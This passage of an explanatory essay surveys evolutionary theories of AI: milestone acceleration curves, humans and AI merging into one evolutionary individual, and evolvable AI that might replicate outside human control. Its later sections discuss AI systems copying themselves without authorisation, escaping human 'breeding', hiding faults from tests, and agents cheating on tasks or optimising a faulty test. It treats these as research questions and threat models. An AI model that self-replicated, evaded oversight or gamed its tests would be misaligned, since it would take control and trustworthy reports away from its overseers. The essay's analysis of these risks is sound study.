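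People might choose dates that get closer together towards the present simply because they know more about recent events. Someone who chose dates this way in 1500 would have found a singularity at about that time. True acceleration could produce the same spacing, so the close fit can't show which explanation is right. Panov worked independently of Modis, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one person's choices alone, but they compiled their lists at about the same time and could share a bias towards the recent past.

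Modis raised this possibility in 2012, when he asked whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was. He later replied that the most important events, such as the domestication of fire, should be remembered. He added that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten much. That makes forgetting less of a worry, but it also means that about six points determine most of a curve with three adjustable constants.

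The date also depends on the method. Panov calculated a singularity in 2004 from his own list, while Korotayev got 2027 from the same list. Another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, used a different list and got 1981.

Modis rejects the singularity altogether. He expects growth to follow an S-shaped curve, which speeds up at first and slows down as it approaches a limit. In his 2025 paper he collects 128 events, 25 of them suggested by ChatGPT, and groups them into the 14 milestones that end with AI in 2023. He assumes that all 14 are equally important, and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. Each milestone therefore adds

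ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the same for all and ΔT is the number of years to the next milestone. Nobody can calculate AI's value yet because the next milestone hasn't arrived. Modis instead reads 0.035 from his fitted curve, which corresponds to a gap of about 29 years and puts the next milestone in 2052. The one after that comes 40 years later, so in his forecast the pace of change is already close to its peak.

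This forecast is more useful than most because another milestone of similar size in the next ten years would count heavily against it. It has already had one setback, since Modis had expected this milestone in about 2033 and AI came ten years early. But the method can't show that AI matters only as much as the Internet, because Modis assumed from the start that the milestones were equally important.

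World population is better evidence than any list of milestones because counting people doesn't require judging which ones are important. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that population since AD 1 had followed the same kind of curve, which would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They did not expect this to happen, and growth began to fall below the curve in the early 1970s. Korotayev thinks the singularity in the milestone curves likewise marks roughly when acceleration gives way to a slowdown.

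He explains the similar curves by arguing that more people produce more inventions, which allow more people to live. If so, slower population growth should eventually slow invention too. AI could break this connection, because machines that do research would increase the number of inventors without increasing the population. Korotayev's evidence for a slowdown in technology and the economy dates from 2018 or earlier, so it can't show whether AI has since reversed the slowdown.

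## Could humans and AI become one evolving individual?

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks whether a person and an AI system could become a single unit of natural selection, as the microbes that formed the first complex cells did. That would be a transition in individuality, which human societies show little sign of having completed. Big History sets a looser test for its thresholds, which don't have to involve reproduction.

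Rainey doubts that people could go through such a transition with one another. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he imagines a state that assigns everyone to a group, forbids migration between groups, and lets successful groups split in two and replace the others. The members of each group would still differ genetically, so a new group might not resemble the one it came from. Members would also gain by breaking any rule that put them at a disadvantage, so Rainey thinks the groups would last only as long as someone outside them enforced the rules.

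A merger between a person and an AI system would be an egalitarian transition, because the partners are unlike. The main obstacle is heredity. People already have children who resemble them, but those children would also have to inherit the AI partner, or something derived from it.

### A law that makes pairs reproduce

Rainey's solution is ecological scaffolding, in which outside conditions make a group reproduce before it has its own mechanism for doing so. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell demonstrated this for his paper with two strains of bacteria that differed only in colour, one red and one green. They put equal numbers of each into 60 small wells, so that every community looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to an even mixture, discarded the rest, and started two new communities from each survivor, each with a sample of about 100 cells. This selection preserved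 yellow communities over 35 rounds. When they chose the 30 survivors at random instead, every community ended up green, because green cells grow faster.

The bacteria couldn't keep the balance themselves, but Rainey expects them to evolve a way to do so if the selection continues. Suppose only one in ten daughter communities closely resembles its parent. A community with two daughters then leaves 0.2 close copies on average. If a mutation makes red cells interact with green ones so that half the daughters resemble the parent, the average rises to 1, and communities with the mutation soon replace the others. In mathematical models, communities that have evolved such interactions still resemble their parents even without the outside conditions.

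For humans, the scaffold could be a law requiring everyone to own an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. The human-AI pairs would vary because each device adapts to its user, and the children's pairs would resemble their parents'. At first only the AI would depend fully on its partner. Rainey expects selection to make people dependent too, until the law is no longer necessary. He calls such transitions "imminently realizable" and points out that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data.

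The law could come soon, but natural selection would take much longer to act on the pairs. The 35 rounds with bacteria took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations of 28 years would take 980 years. Rainey expects faster change because AI can learn from its user and respond at once. For the same reason, he thinks AI matters more than hammers, which extend people's abilities and change as people redesign them, but barely react to anyone. Learning could make people dependent on AI within a few years, but this can happen without natural selection acting on the pair.

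### Dependence and the complex cell

In September 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, returned to the question in an opinion article in *PNAS*. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists the dependencies they have in mind. AI systems already influence people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. People train AI systems, which in turn change how people behave. Those who rely on AI for memory, decisions and coordination may find it increasingly hard to manage without it.

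These are reasonable grounds to expect AI to affect who has children and how many, but none is a form of inheritance. A couple who met through a dating app may have children who use a different app or none.

Rainey and Hochberg use the eukaryotic cell as their model for how humans and AI could become one individual, because it formed from two unrelated microbes that came to depend on each other. The microbes' relationship was probably loose at first, and perhaps hostile. In a human-AI individual, people would handle reproduction and energy while AI handled information. Rainey and Hochberg acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since both microbes came from lineages that had long reproduced independently, whereas people made AI.

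Rainey and Hochberg open their article by describing an AI that spreads through society without replicating. It spreads because economic or other pressures favour systems that last and fit well into human networks. They argue that as people and AI came to depend on each other more, selection could start to act on the two together. Bownds (2025) reproduces the article's opening in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*

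Rainey and Hochberg's argument has a gap. Greater dependence on AI could mean that people who work well with it have more children than people who don't. But for selection to act on the human-AI pair, successful pairs must also leave more pairs like themselves. A single AI that serves everyone and has no offspring can't supply half of a new pair the way a parent supplies half of a child's genes. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) adds that Rainey and Hochberg find it hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive.

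### When a lineage makes its own partner

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) considers how AI differs from the free-living ancestors of mitochondria. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces a new component itself, and parents pass it on reliably enough for the combination to evolve as a unit. Most new components don't lead to a transition. A duplicated gene, for example, can take on a new function but remains part of the same organism.

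Some components do start lineages of their own. Rainey's clearest example is transmissible cancer, which biologists have found in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish. An ordinary tumour dies with its host, but these cancer cells escaped the controls of the body they came from and spread to other animals. Their descendants have since accumulated mutations and undergone natural selection over many generations. A body can therefore give rise to a new evolving population without merging with anything from outside.

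But the cancers remain harmful to the animals they infect, so they illustrate only how a new lineage originates, not how it becomes integrated. For integration, Rainey turns to laboratory experiments with microbes. In some, mutant cells that at first exploited a simple group came to start new groups, much as egg and sperm cells start new bodies. The cells that joined were close relatives, so Rainey classes the result as a fraternal transition. AI would have to be a different kind of partner, one unlike the lineage that made it and then inherited it, and neither example includes such a partner.

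### Three routes

Rainey describes three ways in which AI might become part of a larger individual. They differ mainly in what reproduces.

| Route | How the AI lasts | Do human–AI pairs have offspring? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared AI | Developers retrain and update it | No |
| Replicating AI | It leaves copies that vary and inherit their differences | Only if the copies stay linked to human reproduction |
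| Inherited AI | Children receive AI derived from their parents' | Yes |

Shared AI can keep improving because each version retains much of what developers and users taught the previous one. It can also change which people do best. Crowded cities probably did this too, by favouring people who could resist certain infections, but a city and its inhabitants didn't have offspring together. Similarly, a shared AI could alter human evolution for centuries without any human–AI pair producing another pair.

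Rainey allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Only people would still reproduce, but their success would depend on the AI. He describes this as "edging toward" a transition. The AI that he and Hochberg described in 2025 is also shared, so the later paper makes clear that their original scenario would not by itself create a full evolutionary individual.

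If AI systems could replicate, humans and AI would both have descendants, as the host and the bacteria did when complex cells evolved. Even if AI systems did evolve this way, the two lineages would have to stay together to become one individual. An AI that could make thousands of copies of itself in the time a person takes to have one child would have many opportunities to spread without that person's family. Rainey expects conflicts of interest and says the partners would need ways to sanction each other or choose better partners.

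Inherited AI avoids this problem because parents, or rules that parents follow, do the copying. The law in Rainey's earlier proposal is one such rule. He considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, though he notes that the two routes could lead to the same result. Replicating AI would start outside the human lineage and become attached to it, while inherited AI would be part of human upbringing from the start.

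Rainey is setting out the conditions under which biologists could recognise that humans and AI had become one evolving individual, but he isn't predicting that this will happen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

### Why children have to inherit the pairing

Animal and plant breeders use a simple equation to predict how much a population will change in one generation:

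response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the parents of the next generation exceed the average of their own generation, counting those with more children more heavily. Heritability is the share of that advantage that their offspring inherit. The response is the resulting change in the average.

In an invented example, researchers score how well human–AI pairs do, and the average is 50 points. The average is 60 among pairs in which the person later has children, so the selection differential is 10. For simplicity, the example assumes that the whole advantage comes from how well the person and the AI suit each other.

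- **AI partners reassigned at random:** a child's AI has no connection with the parents' AI, so heritability is 0. The response is 0 × 10 = 0 points, and the next generation averages 50 again.
- **Half the advantage inherited:** children receive AI systems that carry over some of what made their parents' pairs successful, so heritability is 0.5. The response is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, and the next generation averages 55.

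The successful pairs have the same lead in both cases, but it affects the next generation's average only when children inherit some of it. If part of the lead came from the parents' genes, the average could rise even with random reassignment, but that would be ordinary human evolution.

The average can also rise through technical progress. If a company found the best AI system and gave it to everyone, all the pairs might gain 10 points within a week, regardless of which pairs had children. Sharing one system would also remove differences between the pairs, so natural selection would have less to act on. A rapid improvement in what people can do with AI is therefore no evidence that human–AI pairs are evolving.

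Heritability alone can't establish that two things have become one individual. Children often inherit a family farm, and a good farm may help them raise more children of their own. The family and its farm vary, leave descendants and pass on their advantages, yet few biologists would call them a single organism. Rainey says that tools and other artefacts typically remain part of the environment, while an inherited AI would be part of how a child develops. But children also grow up with farms, languages and religions. The further requirements that West and colleagues set, mutual dependence and almost no conflict, are more helpful here. A transition by natural selection requires the pairing of human and AI to be inherited, but inheritance would be only the first step.

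### Today's AI

Rainey classifies today's large language models as shared AI. They change through retraining and don't reproduce independently. So by his account, people who use them are not yet parts of a human–AI individual.

One difficulty is that so many people use the same systems. *AI isn't coming for your job, it's coming for your mind* (2026), a commentary by the investment firm Baillie Gifford, observes that a single model can teach hundreds of millions of people and that a handful of companies supply most of the answers. If two families use the same model, only the parts that differ can explain why one does better, such as the system's stored memories, its settings and how each family uses it.

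Models also don't last long enough, since companies usually replace them within months. A company that did so twice a year would go through 56 models in a human generation of 28 years. Rainey's proposal could still work if parents passed on their data rather than the model, since a child could load a parent's stored conversations into whatever system was current. But the same data might have different effects in a new model, which would lower the heritability.

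Suppliers also have an interest in selling AI products. Because these products spread through sales, they can spread whether or not their users have children, unlike bacteria that pass only from mother to offspring. Suppose an AI companion led its users to have an average of 1.5 children instead of 2, but each user persuaded two friends to subscribe. The product would spread even though its users left fewer descendants. Rainey also worries that governments or political and religious groups could interfere with what parents pass on, to steer children towards those groups' goals. The children might then inherit more from whoever controlled the copying than from their parents.

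*Cognition spaces* (2026) considers another form of transmission, the spread of memes (words, ideas and customs) from person to person, and notes that language models can now recombine them on a large scale. It raises the possibility that human–AI pairs could become a new unit of selection under pressures that are hard to relate to human values. Ideas can spread between people and models, but an idea that moves freely from one user to the next doesn't keep a particular AI with a particular family.

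The pairing would look much more like a biological one if children routinely received AI systems that had adapted to their parents, kept them into adulthood and then passed them on. Researchers could then measure how closely the children's pairs resembled their parents' pairs, and whether the resemblance affected how many children they had. Carmel and colleagues, introducing the 2023 journal issue that included Rainey's first proposal, describe attempts to picture a higher-level human individual as more speculative than the issue's earlier lines of enquiry. They point out that such guesses are hard to judge when the larger entity may not exist or may only be starting to form.

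### Organisations that copy themselves

Humans and AI might become one evolving individual faster through companies than through families. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, argues that businesses rarely reproduce because training people and transferring an organisation's structure are expensive. AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, could make this cheap. Once agents had learned how a firm worked, someone could copy them to a new site, where they would recruit and train people to fill the remaining jobs. Firms that earned more could found more daughter firms, which would inherit the routines that had made their parents successful.

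This is a theoretical argument in a short conference abstract, and Schönfeldt calls the results preliminary. It suggests how a new firm could inherit its organisation from a parent, which ordinary firms need not do. Rainey, who credits Schönfeldt with ideas on this subject, argues that such firms would tend to select, train and keep people who complied with the AI-directed routines.

Restaurant chains already copy their routines into new outlets, but a new outlet usually follows the head office's manual rather than the habits of one parent outlet. If every branch received the same updates, successful branches would not pass on their own habits to new ones. AI-run firms would form lineages only if each daughter firm kept some of its own parent's peculiarities. Competitors could also weaken inheritance by buying the same AI agents or hiring away the staff.

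People would join such a firm by being hired, and their children would be free to work elsewhere. Selection could therefore act on the firm while people remained separate biological individuals. The staff could still lose a good deal of freedom at work.

Competition between groups can also favour people who do more of the work themselves. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) uses a computer simulation to compare people who ask AI for advice but do most of the work with people who let AI do most of it. Both kinds of use make people's output less varied, but handing over the work does so more, which slows innovation. People who hand over the work prevail when individuals compete, but those who keep doing it themselves can win when groups compete, because their groups have more variety to explore. This happens only if the boundaries between groups are strong. Modern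 societies and firms constantly exchange members and ideas, so they may not meet that condition.

### Shared minds and computational mergers

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks whether a person and an AI could become one mind, even if they did become one unit of selection. Shi presents this as a supplement to Rainey and Hochberg's theory, not a criticism of it, and distinguishes five levels of integration:

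1. A person uses AI for a task and could remove it without changing any mental habits.
2. AI helps a person to find or organise information, but the person sets the goals and judges the results. This is common today.
3. The person and the AI develop lasting routines in which each regularly responds to the other. This is starting to happen.
4. Their shared records make what they do next depend on their history together. This is possible with some AI agents.
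5. They jointly maintain and revise memories of events, which guide the person's reasoning, actions and feelings. Nobody has established that this happens.

A satellite navigation system can be indispensable and still be only an external aid. At the highest level of integration, a person's recollection would change the AI's record, and what the AI retrieved would measurably change how the person later remembered the event. Shi suggests looking for such effects across many sessions and different kinds of task. People would also still need to be able to correct the shared record.

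Many biological collectives evolve as units without having anything like a single mind. A human and an AI might also share a mind without evolving as a unit. For example, a childless person might reach Shi's highest level with an AI, but if nobody inherited the pairing, it would end when that person died.

Mullins makes a more direct objection in *The Next Evolutionary Individual*, a blog post that also promotes a personal AI product. The post argues that an evolutionary individual needs closed feedback loops, in which a system acts, observes the consequences and adjusts, whereas current language models stop learning after training. Continual learning would probably tie people and AI more closely together. But feedback doesn't make something a unit of selection, since a thermostat has a closed feedback loop and doesn't reproduce.

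Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a technology executive at Google, makes a claim that sounds similar to Rainey's but requires much less. The last part of his 2025 book, *What is Intelligence?*, is titled "Evolutionary Transition". The Berkman Klein Center's description of a talk about the book presents the major transitions and the development of AI as stages of a single process, "computational symbiogenesis". The biologist Lynn Margulis championed the idea of symbiogenesis, in which different organisms merge to form new kinds of organism.

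Agüera y Arcas holds that living things have always literally been computers. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports his argument that two computers that start to cooperate become one parallel computer, so repeated mergers produce ever more powerful computation. His main experiment used a programming language with only eight instructions. He started with random bytes, and after a few million interactions between them, programs appeared that copied themselves and became more complex.

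The experiment shows that self-copying programs can arise without anyone writing them, which is relevant to how life began and whether AI could evolve, but it doesn't involve a person and an AI that reproduce together. Agüera y Arcas's idea of a merger also depends on cooperation in computing, not on joint inheritance. By his standard, a person who solves a problem with a chatbot has already formed a larger computer with it, even if the two never work together again, whereas Rainey's standard would require them to leave descendants that inherited the partnership.

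## Could AI become an evolving lineage of its own?

A self-copying AI system could become half of a human–AI individual only if its copies stayed with particular human families. Without that link, it might form a separate lineage with its own descendants and inherited differences, and people would then be part of its environment.

### Digital information as an inheritance system

Language was the last major transition in Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's book, but Maynard Smith told the biologist Richard Dawkins in April 1997 that "it's not the last one that's going to happen". In the interview, recorded for Web of Stories, an online archive of recorded memories, he said their theory did not deal with the transition that people were living through, in which information passes electronically between people and between generations. *The Origins of Life* (Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, 1999) likewise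 suggests that electronic information may be another major transition.

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) estimate in *Information in the Biosphere* that the world stored about 5 × 10²¹ bytes of digital information in 2014. That was about 500 times the 10¹⁹ bytes needed to store the genomes of all 7.2 billion people then alive. All the DNA in all the cells on Earth would fill about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes. Gillings and colleagues calculate that digital storage could match this in about 110 years if it kept growing by 30–38 per cent a year. The 110-year figure assumes the higher rate; at 30 per cent it would take about 135 years.

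These totals have little bearing on evolution. A billion copies of a video take up a billion times as much space as one, but they give selection no new variants to act on.

Copying accuracy matters more, because selection can build only on differences that last. Gillings and colleagues give rough error rates of one in 100 million to one in 10 billion per nucleotide of DNA, and as low as one in 10¹⁷ for digital code. At one error per billion, a copy of a person's 6.2 billion nucleotides would contain about six errors. At the best digital rate, someone could copy a one-terabyte file about 12,500 times before expecting one wrong bit. Software therefore hardly ever mutates by accident, and most new variants come from deliberate changes by people or programs.

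For this reason, Gillings and colleagues call digital evolution more Lamarckian than Darwinian. In Lamarckian inheritance, offspring inherit improvements their parents acquired during life. Wikipedia's editors, for example, mostly make deliberate changes, and later versions of a page keep many of them. Gillings and colleagues conclude that a major transition is already merging technology, biology and society. They leave open whether digital and biological information will compete through natural selection or combine in a superorganism.

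Digital storage is less clearly a new kind of inheritance. If writing was not a major transition, a faster and more accurate form of writing isn't one either. In *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information in Ecosystem Transformations*, Robin, Denton and colleagues (2021) look for the novelty in what produces the information. They distinguish five levels: genes, chemical changes that affect how genes work, learning, records outside the body (from scent trails to books), and "dark information", which computers produce and nobody could reproduce without them. For instance, people can check whether facial recognition software picked out the right person, but they may be unable to follow how it did so.

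Machines can also produce information that people can follow. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The agents reached a proposed solution, then spent 17 hours formalising it and verifying it with Lean, a program that checks proofs. The fifth level is therefore better identified by whether a machine produced the information than by whether people find it hard to understand. But a new source of information is not a new lineage. The agents kept promising ideas and built on them, which gave the ideas descendants without requiring the agents to have any.

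### What would make AI evolvable?

To evolve, a lineage needs copies that vary, pass on their differences and leave different numbers of further copies. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI agents meet these conditions. They vary because they use different algorithms, data and computing resources. They inherit traits because developers adapt them from earlier versions, and they can also learn from one another. Those that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace people and other AI systems. Hendrycks expected this competition to produce the drives for survival, dominance and resources that evolved creatures typically have.

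A program can spread through an economy without founding a lineage, so the argument wrongly equates replacement with reproduction. When a company replaces its clerks with a program, it adds a copy of that program, but the developer decides whether the next version will resemble it.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *PNAS*, April 2026) makes a more cautious claim. It defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and says that such AI may soon emerge from current research. Evolvable AI would not have to match human intelligence to be dangerous. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects.

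Müller and colleagues expect such systems to evolve faster than organisms, partly because they could inherit acquired traits. An animal's genes don't pass on what it has learned, but a copied agent can start with everything its parent had stored. An AI system could also take in working code from elsewhere. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compares this to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics by picking up genes from other lineages. The bacteria don't have to wait for the right mutation, because another lineage has already evolved it. Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could similarly predict what it would need in order to spread, then find code that provides it.

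Today's language models already inherit acquired traits in one sense. *Instrumental succession* (2026) likens their training on human writing to Lamarckian inheritance, because the words and phrases that people use most often become part of the model. However, this inheritance passes from people to AI, and an AI lineage would also need traits that pass from one AI system to its descendants.

Lo and Zhao compare the speeds of these kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. In each generation only one of two actions lets an individual reproduce. The first action succeeds with probability p, and the members of a lineage choose it with probability f. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if f = p, because one that always chose the same action would die out the first time the other succeeded. Any other value of f reduces growth by

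loss = p × log(p/f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If p is 0.8 and f is 0.5, the loss is about 0.19 with natural logarithms, so the lineage typically falls about 18 per cent further behind the best one each generation.

In the Darwinian version of the model, f stays fixed within each lineage, and the population adapts only as better lineages become more common. A lineage with the best value of f that started as one individual in a million would typically need about 72 generations to make up half the population. In the Lamarckian version, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. If each generation closed half the remaining gap to the best value, f would rise from 0.5 to 0.78 in four generations. In the third version, which Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, each agent decides how many variants of itself to try and keeps the best one. They prove that this version is the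 fastest of the three if learning is effective enough.

An agent that searches faster may also go wrong faster. Suppose a faulty test gives the highest score to agents with f = 0.3, although the best value is 0.8. Agents that start at 0.5 will move towards 0.3, and their scores will improve while their true loss rises from 0.19 to 0.53. Lo and Zhao show that trying more variants only brings them to the wrong value sooner. Natural selection on actual results may eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly. The model assumes that agents form lineages, so it can show how fast evolvable AI might change but not whether it will appear.

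### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller and colleagues think the risk depends heavily on who controls reproduction. In a "breeder" setting, people choose the criteria for success and which systems have descendants. In an "ecosystem" setting, no one fully controls reproduction, and the systems that become common are those that spread well.

Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is one of their examples of an ecosystem. Parasites that exploit other programs evolve there without anyone designing them, and then further parasites evolve that exploit the first ones. Tierra shows that cheating can evolve among very simple programs, but because researchers keep it in a closed system, it does not show that such programs could survive on the open Internet.

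The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025, is closer to current AI development. It picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests that version on programming tasks. Successful agents stay in the archive and can become parents. Their descendants may also be better at modifying code, so the process can improve itself. Müller and colleagues consider this a step towards an ecosystem.

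The breeder setting fits Turchin's definition of a metasystem well, because people control both what the copies do and how new ones are made. An escape from breeding would remove that control, so it would be the reverse of a metasystem transition. In agent-directed evolution, an AI system would control how AI systems change. Under Turchin's formula, this would be a new level of control, whether or not people remained above it.

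### Are current systems bred or feral?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already compared AI to domesticated animals in a reply to Hendrycks. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they accept that AI development satisfies the minimal definition of natural selection. But they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more, and that developers can select for obedience and docility. In the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

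Boudry's commentary on evolvable AI, published in *PNAS* in July 2026, condenses a longer essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and that an agent's results on those tests largely determine whether it has offspring. None of its agents reproduces in the wild. He is right about this example, which shows that AI systems can form lineages but that people are still breeding them.

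Müller and colleagues argued that control weakens when anyone can copy and modify a model. A developer may select for safety, while later users select for systems that hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, since thousands of people with different tastes produced the breeds of dog. Someone who develops a harmful system is responsible for it, just as a tobacco company is responsible for an addictive cigarette. The distinction between breeding and blind selection is fair, but it gives little comfort if the breeders want systems that spread and resist removal, because they could deliberately produce much of what blind selection would have produced.

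The two sides also disagree about whether greater intelligence makes AI harder to control. Müller and colleagues say that farmers bred animals for traits that did not make them harder to control, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which might. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while many current agents can also run code, use websites and rent computers. The chess comparison shows that skill alone doesn't make AI harder to control, but it is weak evidence about skill combined with that kind of access.

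Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeding can fail even while people control it, because developers can only judge complex systems by how they behave and so can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure, but 100 million uses after release would produce about 100 failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also judged animals by appearance and behaviour, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a developer may release millions of copies of an AI system with a hidden fault, whereas a dog with such a fault is a single animal.

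Testing can also favour faults that the test misses. Imagine 1,000 variants of an AI system, of which 100 hide a fault, and a test that catches 90 of the 100. The developers discard those 90, so the share of faulty variants falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. This supports Boudry's view that developers select against bad behaviour. But the test missed the other ten, and if their descendants inherit whatever hid the fault, it will miss them too. Müller and colleagues make this argument about control in general and compare it with antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria unless they kill all of them.

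Boudry's deeper objection is about motives. In his view, genes have interests because a gene's effects change how common it becomes. A language model that deceives someone gains no descendants by it, so he thinks it only appears to deceive, a behavior it learned from human writing. This is a good reason not to attribute an evolved survival instinct to current models, but evolution can start without such an instinct. The first replicating molecules had no interests, and their descendants evolved because copies that happened to last and multiply became common. An AI system could likewise begin to copy itself because of its training, and selection could then act on the copies.

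Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but they disagree about how urgent the danger is and how it would end. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry thinks this principle has often caused harm by blocking useful technologies, such as nuclear power. If some AI systems did escape, he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI on the defending side. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is only partly reassuring, because a parasite needs living hosts, while an AI system that ran its own power stations and factories might not need people.

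### Do current systems meet the conditions?

By late 2026, AI systems met every condition for evolution in some form, but mostly in separate places or under human direction.

| Condition | What exists | What evolution outside human control would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Cheap, exact copies, which people usually make | Copies that keep themselves running and copy themselves again |
| Variation | People and AI systems modify prompts, code and models | Little more |
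| Heredity | Some agents pass modified code to their descendants | Inheritance that lasts without people to maintain it |
| Unequal reproduction | Tests, developers and customers favour some systems | Success that depends on a system's own ability to spread |

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases without explicit instructions or authorisation. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it makes an ecosystem possible. But a lineage also needs copies of copies that differ in ways that matter.

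The 2022 essay *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans until they can replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. That is too strict as a test of whether something evolves. Maize depends on farmers to sow it, and viruses depend on their hosts' cells to copy them, yet both evolve. The requirement is a more reasonable test of whether AI could outlast people, because a lineage that relied on human electricians and chip factories would end when they stopped working.

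AI agents can also learn from one another, as Hendrycks noted. Agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem shared their findings during the search, and a bad habit could presumably spread the same way.

However, behaviour that spreads between agents isn't yet heredity across generations. An agent that imitates its neighbour doesn't become the neighbour's descendant, and the neighbour doesn't gain any copies of itself by being imitated.

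Suppose that 5 per cent of agents cheat on their tasks at the start of a project, and others imitate them until half cheat by the end. If the operators then delete all the agents and start the next project with fresh copies of the original model, about 5 per cent will cheat again. If the new agents instead receive the old agents' memories, or a developer trains the next model on records of the project, they may cheat at a much higher rate from the start, in which case the habit would have passed from one generation to the next. For selection to favour the habit, agents or groups with it would also have to leave more successors than those without it.

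Agents' habits might evolve even if the agents did not. A habit that agents copied accurately, altered slightly and passed on could compete with other habits, as words and customs do among people. That would be cultural evolution rather than the evolution of an AI lineage, and a habit would need to outlast a single project to build up many changes.

### Rules about copying

Müller and colleagues propose restrictions on replication, inheritance and selection. Developers would need permission before a system could replicate. Regulators would treat model variants, including small add-ons and merged models, as genetic material, and would try to change the pressures on AI systems so that deception and escape gave them no advantage. The HUN-REN Centre goes further in its announcement, saying that central human control over reproduction must be "absolute and complete". Such control would be hard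 to achieve for openly released models already in circulation, because anyone can copy their files.

A rule against evolvable AI also needs some way to recognise it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that assessors look at the whole system around a model and check for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in ways that later versions can inherit.
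- It can rewrite, retrain or combine parts of itself.
- Something favours some variants over others, such as test scores, sales or success at evading controls.
- It has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or institutions.

Rana and Singh ask whether a system can become a lineage. A very capable chatbot with no lasting memory and no tools might score low, while a weaker agent that could save its improvements and rent computers might score high. They also want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, test that they can shut it down, and release only variants they can later revoke. They would forbid systems from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision.

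These rules are clearer than a general ban on "evolvable" AI, but Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property is too much. Nearly every useful agent has some memory and some access to the outside world, and customers select among all commercial products. One possible measure, borrowed from epidemiology, is the average number of further copies that each unsupervised copy leaves. The population dies out if this average is below one and grows if it is above one. At an average of 0.8, 1,000 copies would shrink to about 107 after ten rounds of copying, while at 1.2 they would grow to about 6,200. A regulator could set a limit well below one, though the average would be hard to measure before an escape.

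### Would an AI lineage be a major transition?

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could change the units of evolution and the material that carries them, a possible "Life 2.0". According to Brooks, they compare three trends in AI with earlier transitions: systems are becoming larger and more complex, new training methods reorganise how systems process information, and teams of agents make it harder to say what counts as one AI system. Brooks replies in Open Forum that ordinary evolution also produces such changes on a smaller scale, so these trends are not yet evidence of a major transition. He says that an entirely new realm of intelligent life would qualify, as would a human–machine partnership that became a new kind of individual.

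Szathmáry's own 2015 criteria are harder to satisfy because they require units that once reproduced independently to join. An AI lineage that could pass on acquired skills and borrow working code would have a new inheritance system, but that system, like language, would not join any independent units.

The name "Life 2.0" suggests a closer comparison with the origin of life, which Maynard Smith placed before the first major transition. AI could also be what Szathmáry calls a filial transition, in which a new evolving system arises inside an existing organism, as the immune system did. AI arose inside human society, but society is not clearly an organism, and an AI lineage might leave it. Transmissible cancer may be the nearest precedent, because it began in an animal's body and became a separate lineage that lives as a parasite in other animals.

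AI systems could still go through a transition in individuality among themselves. Suppose agents that could once copy themselves separately came to depend on their teammates and could copy themselves only as a team. The team would then be a larger individual, and the agents would be its parts. Today's teams are not at that stage, because people or other programs assemble them for a task and dissolve them afterwards.

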